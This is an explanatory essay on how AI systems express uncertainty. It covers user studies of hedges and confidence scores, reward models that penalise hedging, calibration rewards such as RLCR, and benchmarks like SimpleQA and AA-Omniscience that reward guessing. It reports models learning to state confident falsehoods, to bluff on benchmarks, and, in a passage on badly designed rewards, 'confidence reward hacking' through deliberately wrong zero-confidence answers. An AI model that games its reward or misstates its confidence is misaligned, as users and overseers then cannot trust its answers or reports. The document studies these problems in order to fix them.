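Even when an assistant correctly marks its doubtful answers, its users' decisions may not improve, because users also need a better option than accepting those answers. The sorting assistant described at the start marked 60 answers "90%", of which 54 were right, and 40 answers "40%", of which 16 were right. A user who accepts all of them gets 70 of the 100 right. A user who works out the 40 doubtful ones independently and gets 80% of them right ends up with 86. But a user who also finds those questions hard, and gets only 30% of them right, ends up with 66, which is worse than ignoring the warnings.

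This seems to have happened in a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Poelitz and colleagues cite. People were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with high confidence, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A warning is probably more useful when the user can consult a reliable source, such as a doctor or an official document, than when the only alternative is the user's own guess.

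People may also fail to use the information they are given. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people solve visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw the probability the AI gave each option. The second group averaged 60.5% correct, which was not significantly better than the first.

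The researchers then applied a simple rule to the second group's results. They took the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. This scored 69.5%. They devised the rule afterwards, so the figure may be optimistic, but it suggests that the probabilities contained information that people had not fully used.

On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, no better than the 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which was again right 60% of the time. People who saw an explanation written by the AI got 72.5% right, because they accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Explanations may have helped here because people can check an argument about a logic puzzle step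 by step. They did not help in the visual puzzles, where people who saw them corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. Each group had just 20 people, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

More detailed uncertainty is not necessarily more useful either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, repeated much of the design of Kim and colleagues' experiment with 192 people. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. None of these significantly changed how often people got the question right:

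| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong, perhaps because a few red words made the unmarked ones seem reliable. Scores for each step did not change agreement much, but people checked the answers less. They opened the links in the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of consulting outside sources. That would save time if the scores were reliable, but the researchers deliberately did not select for reliable scores, since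 current models are often overconfident even when wrong. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences between them.

The value of a hedge depends heavily on which answers get it, as Poelitz and colleagues found in an experiment published in September 2026. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI that can see the pieces picks one, but the person can't see which. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1, which had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time, and asked whether they would accept each move or intervene.

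Some people saw the AI's original message, which was often vague, and others saw the same message with a precise description of the piece. For a third group, the researchers, who knew the right answers, also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. For a fourth, they added hedges wherever the model's own reported beliefs were most uncertain, as a real assistant would have to do. The last column combines the first two, counting a decision as good if the person accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one:

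| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With a description and well-placed hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With a description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |

A precise description helped people a great deal even when it did not mention uncertainty, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further. The model's own hedges did not improve decisions beyond the description alone and may have made them slightly worse.

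Checking calibration alone would not have revealed this problem. Across all 554 recorded moves, the model's average confidence was 55%, close to its accuracy of 53%. But on the harder moves in this experiment, its confidence distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (a discrimination of 0.5). Of the moves it hedged on, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all these harder moves.

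Misplaced hedges on right moves lowered acceptance from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, 62% instead of 56%. That last difference is small and could be chance, but people who have seen an assistant hedge might reasonably take an unhedged answer as a sign of confidence. An assistant that hedges by default could therefore make its unflagged errors more convincing.

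## How training discourages or rewards stated doubt

In the puzzle experiment, the hedges that helped people most came from researchers who knew which moves were wrong. An assistant has to decide for itself where to hedge, and training rarely rewards it for admitting that it might be wrong, because developers mostly reward answers that people prefer or answers that are correct.

### How a dislike of hedges enters a model

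A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then add preference training, which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the answers people chose should score higher than the ones they rejected.
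3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

If two answers have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the reward model is in effect predicting that people will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁))

so equal scores mean an even split and a lead of 3 points means 95%. During training, the developer grades these predictions with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the reward model does best by predicting people's preferences accurately, including a dislike of hedges if they have one. The third step can then exaggerate the dislike. Even if people prefer the plain version of an answer only 55% of the time, that version gets the higher score, and an assistant that learns to maximise its score will choose it almost every time.

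Zhou and colleagues looked for a dislike of hedging in four collections of preference data, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. These differences are small, and some of the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, because writers tend to hedge when they know less.

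A reward model trained on these data produced much more lopsided scores. When Zhou and colleagues gave it only the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that people prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. It is odd to score an opening without an answer, so this may overstate the effect. The models changed in the same direction. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned version used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version with preference training used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

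Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed that stating low confidence can lower an answer's score even when the answer itself is unchanged. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the confident copy, even when people had rejected the answer. Preference data seldom include numerical confidence, so the reward models had probably generalised from verbal hedges and treated "2 out of 10" as another hedge.

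They also compared two models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence in their answers to common-sense questions was spread across the scale before this training and concentrated at the top afterwards. One model had learned directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, so training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers people chose and to low confidence on answers they rejected. The second scores the answer without its stated confidence and compares that score with a running average. Higher confidence then raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. For example, if the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a confidence of 9 out of 10 and 2.4 with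 a confidence of 2. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with a confidence of 9 and 1.6 with a confidence of 2.

Both remedies reduced miscalibration without much effect on accuracy, and neither requires a set of correct answers. That makes them easier to apply, but the model learns to state high confidence in answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are true. The second remedy also has the same weakness as a penalty equal to the unsquared gap. Because the adjustment rises linearly with stated confidence, the report that earns the most reward is always 0 or 10 rather than an intermediate value such as 6.

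### Newer reward models and AI judges

Two years later, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in all five reward models they tested in *One Bias After Another*, including the top model in a prominent ranking and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on these scores would be rewarded for leaving its doubt unstated when it was likely to be wrong.

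Fein and colleagues then found a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The corrected models tended to score plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on the rest, and did as well as before on a general test. A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less dependable. At full strength, it doubled the correlation between the preferred label and correctness in one model but more than halved it in two others.

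The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected models, so nobody knows how much difference users would notice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that correcting one bias can shift training towards another. It cites evidence that raters overlook more factual errors in assertive text, which would give confident mistakes a further advantage.

Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't solve this. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing confidence or doubt, and more heavily for doubt. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested 12 biases, found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

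Training can affect the probabilities a model gives its answers as well as its wording. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base models and their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions and measured the probability each model gave to the words of its own answer. The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the finished version. Finished models have been through both fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage raised the error.

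Some of this damage may be easy to reverse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which preference-trained models looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The models' probabilities, like the inflated assistant's figures, had been too extreme but still informative. But chatbot users see only the model's words and can't adjust its temperature.

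### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. In mathematics, for example, software compares the model's answer with the known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. No rater is involved, so a rater's dislike of hedges can't affect the reward. But "I don't know" also earns 0, so guessing can only raise the model's score, as in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. The reward is also the same whether the model calls its answer certain or a guess, so it does nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate.

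One possible remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tried this with a small model and school mathematics problems. At the start, about 70% of the answers the model gave were right, so answering raised its expected score at penalties below about 2.3, and at those penalties it kept answering.

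With a penalty of about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because training soon raised its accuracy above the 75% it needed. With a penalty of about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and then stopped answering altogether, even problems it could have solved. Neither penalty produced a model that abstained on a sizeable share of the problems and answered the rest.

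Telling trained models about a penalty has also had little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and as the penalty rose they soon scored worse than a model that always abstained.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

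A reward can also depend on how confident the model said it was. In Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared gap between *q* and that result, which is the Brier penalty. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

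| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model states confidence *q* in an answer whose chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when the model reports its chance honestly (*q* = *p*). The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

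RLCR's reward needs both the correctness score and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence, and receive no penalty, while an answer with an honestly stated 60% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.24. With both parts, the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the honest one earns 0.36 on average.

Damani and colleagues prove that this works for any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty, as long as the reward for being right is large enough to outweigh that penalty. The logarithmic score does not qualify because its penalty is unbounded. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer honestly given with 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score higher. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in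 reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that models can learn it selectively on realistic data if the reward is badly designed.

The proof shows which behaviour is rewarded most, but not that training will produce it. It also assumes that each answer has a definite chance, *p*, of being right. An answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, so *p* has to mean the chance given what the model can work out. A model that knows little about a subject could meet the proof's standard by giving every answer the same modest confidence.

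Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Discrimination, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Discrimination, unfamiliar |
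|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the model rewarded only for correctness was better calibrated than the base model, but only because it was right more often. On unfamiliar questions, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. On both kinds of question, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy, and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones.

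The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, about the same as if answers given with 80% confidence were right 60% of the time. The RLCR model also gave conflicting answers to the same unfamiliar question with confidences that added up to more than 100%, much like the security officials who were too ready to believe whichever claim they saw.

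### Attempts to improve on it

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get a similar effect without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, they look at the probability it gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100, and fine-tune it to reduce the average Brier penalty across those figures. How well this worked varied by model. On familiar questions, it cut calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

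Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, kept the RLCR reward but also asked the model how confident it was in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses points for any gap between its two confidence figures. If the answer is wrong, it loses points for having trusted its reasoning. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and tested it on unfamiliar reasoning and factual questions:

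| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The calibration error is lower than with RLCR, but the added penalties reward the model for understating its confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, for example, the model would maximize its expected reward on an answer with a 60% chance of being right by stating a confidence of about 48%. This may help a model that starts out overconfident, but it removes the guarantee that honest confidence gets the highest reward. The method also barely improved discrimination. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, both RLCR and RL-ARC scored only 0.54 on unfamiliar questions, so the model's confidence would hardly have helped a user decide which answers to check.

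Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and models almost never try stating low confidence. In the three models they studied, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 0.5 before this training began. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its discrimination did not improve. The model had mostly learned to choose among a few high confidence figures so that its average confidence matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

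Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers for each target, so that it sees low confidence as often as high. Across 16 tests, this improved both calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four related methods.

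A single confidence figure also doesn't show what else might be true. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to train a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient coughing blood, the model might answer tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be plausible, its three answers included more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a user who read only the first answer would have been worse off.

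### When a model is confidently wrong

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines whether a model that learns to predict its own accuracy is recognising the truth or only recognising when its own answer is firm. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and the researchers read the prediction from its internal activity.

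For each question they also calculated the model's consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has high consistency and zero accuracy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on topics they had not trained on. The predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. On medicine, where the test topics were new, they followed consistency (how often the model gave the same answer) more closely than accuracy. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The predictions were badly wrong mainly on questions where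 the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the predictions reflected consistency more the further a question was from the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from experience how well it does on a familiar topic, as an outside observer could. On an unfamiliar topic it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

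If an assistant always names the wrong station as the first to show *To Serve and Protect*, this kind of training would probably lead it to give that wrong answer confidently. The assistant would warn users only on questions where its answers vary.

These results come from small models that were trained with supervised learning instead of a calibration reward and answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models that work through a problem first might catch some of their confident mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence estimates were much better after it attempted mathematics problems, which suggests this. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' stated confidence, including GPT-4o's.

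In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more attempts. In 6 of the 17 wrong answers, all of the attempts agreed, so checking for consistency would have missed more than a third of the errors. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with a discrimination of about 0.95, compared with less than 0.8 for agreement among the attempts. On those questions, at least, stated confidence must have reflected something besides consistency. The comparison is fragile, though, because it rests on only 17 errors.

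A confidence figure based on how consistently a model answers can still be calibrated on average. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 80 questions in some field, and 76 of them are right. Then "95%" is accurate for the group, even though the four wrong answers carry it too. In a field full of popular myths, the model might get only 56 of 80 right but answer just as consistently and still report "95%". A developer who knew which fields to check and had the right answers could correct the figure by training the model on questions from those fields. Without that training, the model would need outside evidence, such as a web search or a test of the code it wrote, to detect that a consistent answer was wrong.

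## Benchmarks that reward guessing

A developer that trains a model to admit doubt still has to compare it with rival models, usually through benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and leaderboards that rank models by their scores. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right, so they treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer and give full credit for a lucky guess.

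*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, released a first version in September 2025 and published the final one in *Nature* the following April. They asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered a mathematical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek something called "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

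### Facts that appear only once

The errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some come from false statements in that text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if all of it were true.

A model that sees enough examples can learn the rules of spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a million other birthdays won't help the model predict it. The base model has still learned that a date follows "was born on", so it supplies one, and the date is almost certainly wrong.

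How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has never seen, which nobody can count directly. But Alan Turing found that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, should expect to see more new ones. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

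In the more general proof, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate in writing sentences is at least about twice its error rate in classifying them as correct or incorrect. Any model that can write a sentence can also classify one, by checking whether it gives the sentence a probability above some cutoff. If nothing in the training data separates a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model can't classify those dates correctly, so it can't reliably write the right one either.

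The result applies to base models whose probabilities match the training text overall, which is different from having calibrated stated confidence. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. Later training can teach a model to abstain. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Pretraining therefore explains where the errors come from, but not why later training hasn't removed more of them.

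### When guessing pays

Benchmarks that score only accuracy encourage guessing, as does training that rewards only correct answers. In both cases, abstaining earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better on average.

A penalty for errors changes this, as it does in training. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns on average

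*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average under plain accuracy. With a penalty of 3 it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain, although it knows exactly as much as before.

A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of deducting 3 points for a wrong answer. Suppose it gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A guess with a 60% chance of being right still earns 0.6 points on average, which is less than the 0.75 for abstaining.

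Some exams for people already work like this. The first version of the paper lists three Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of two American admissions tests, the SAT and GRE. Candidates know the scoring rule, so they can decide when to guess. AI benchmarks that penalise errors have mostly done so without telling the model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. One reason is that the right penalty for an error depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If the penalty isn't stated, a bold model will do better when it is mild and a cautious model when it is harsh. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how readily it answers.

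They also want to add these rules to the benchmarks developers already compete on. Specialised tests of hallucination exist, but they rarely appear on the main leaderboards, so developers face few consequences for doing badly on them. Rothman had a similar advantage as a journal editor, because researchers already wanted to publish in his journal.

### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common plain accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included tests of science and mathematics, a programming test called SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. SWE-bench gives a model the same score for a faulty repair as for admitting that it couldn't find a working one.

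The tenth, WildBench, has AI judges rate replies to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help in any meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors scores 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance. AI judges also sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones, which adds to the incentive to bluff.

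Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the larger collections behind these leaderboards include tests in which "I don't know" is correct. In one, the model is asked whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb when it has been told only that both fled the scene. But Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the ten, so developers evidently care about these scores.

Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and publishes their calibration error, but its main ranking still uses accuracy. Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error alone is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and reports 0% has the worst possible score. The first model is honest, but its users would be better off if it abstained.

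### Testing a simple check

The effect of plain scoring is easy to see in two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

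The accuracy score favors o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. Its lead disappeared when the question included instructions that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly but guessed less often without those instructions.

The main experiment tested whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple way of reducing errors. A model answers each question twice and compares the answers. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The researchers ran this check on four leading models in February 2026, using the same 4,326 questions. The arrows in this table show the change from adding the check. The first two columns come from questions that did not mention scoring, and the last from questions that included the amount of credit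 the model would get for abstaining.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer judged on accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it improved the score in the last column.

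With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the check would raise its score if the benchmark deducted a little more than half a point per error. For the other three models, a smaller penalty would be enough.

The penalty would also have favoured the check if the question had not mentioned it. Scored that way, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.43 to 0.52. What stating the rule adds is a chance for the model to adapt. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it didn't know about the penalty and 0.22 when it did. When the question instead told models to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. (With no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers replaced the check with a step that picked the better of the two answers. This also raised accuracy.)

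The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, unlike the 11 models in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which almost never abstained. But they still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

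The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a cautious model, but not whether developers would choose that model. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they select data and training methods, but they don't measure how much of today's guessing this causes. The check also needs extra computation for every question and misses any error that the model makes twice.

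### What a stated penalty leaves out

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. This matters for a default norm, which covers what an assistant does when nobody has mentioned uncertainty. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states a penalty for errors and still guess confidently in ordinary conversation. A benchmark that penalises errors without saying so comes closer to testing the default, but its designers have to decide how heavily to penalise errors on behalf of users they know nothing about. Using both kinds of test would show whether a model can adjust its caution and how cautious it is without instructions.

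A model that can only answer or abstain also cannot reply "KVOS, about 60% sure". With a penalty of 3, its best policy is to withhold the name, which is the loss of useful answers that Yona and colleagues object to. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to handle hedges such as "I would guess". In the first version of the paper, they also warn that numerical confidence can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

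Asking the same question with several different penalties recovers some of the missing detail. If a model answers when the threshold is 50% but abstains when it is 75%, its confidence must lie somewhere between them. With enough thresholds, this becomes equivalent to scoring a stated probability. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining, and spreads *t* evenly from 0 to 1. A model with confidence *q* answers whenever *t* is below *q*. If its real chance of being right is *p*, its average score is

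*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = ½ + ½[*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²]

The part in square brackets is the average reward in RLCR, the training method that combines correctness with the Brier penalty, so the score is highest when the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right. A developer could use such a benchmark to check a model's confidence without asking for a percentage, and then let the assistant express that confidence to users as a hedge. The experiment's four thresholds, from 0 to 90%, allow only a coarse version of this check.

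### How far scoring has changed

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark that penalises errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining counts as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the same as the reward for a right one, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

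Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models at first scored only slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

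Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully right, including abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40 of every 100 questions overall. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly explains the rate as the share of all answers that are incorrect.

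Scores have risen sharply since then. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, with 67 points and 79% accuracy. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In about a year, Google's models have gone from guessing on most of the questions they couldn't answer to almost never doing so.

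Fable 5.2 is less cautious. Its scores imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or answers only partly on about 9%, so it gives a wrong answer on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Whether it deserves first place depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, a rival that got 60% right and 2% wrong would score 58, well behind Fable's 67. With a penalty of 3, the rival would score 54 and Fable only 43, unless the higher penalty led Fable to abstain more.

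A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. In June, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. In December, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to another very small model, with 1.7 billion. The rate shows what a model does when it can't give the right answer, but not how often that happens.

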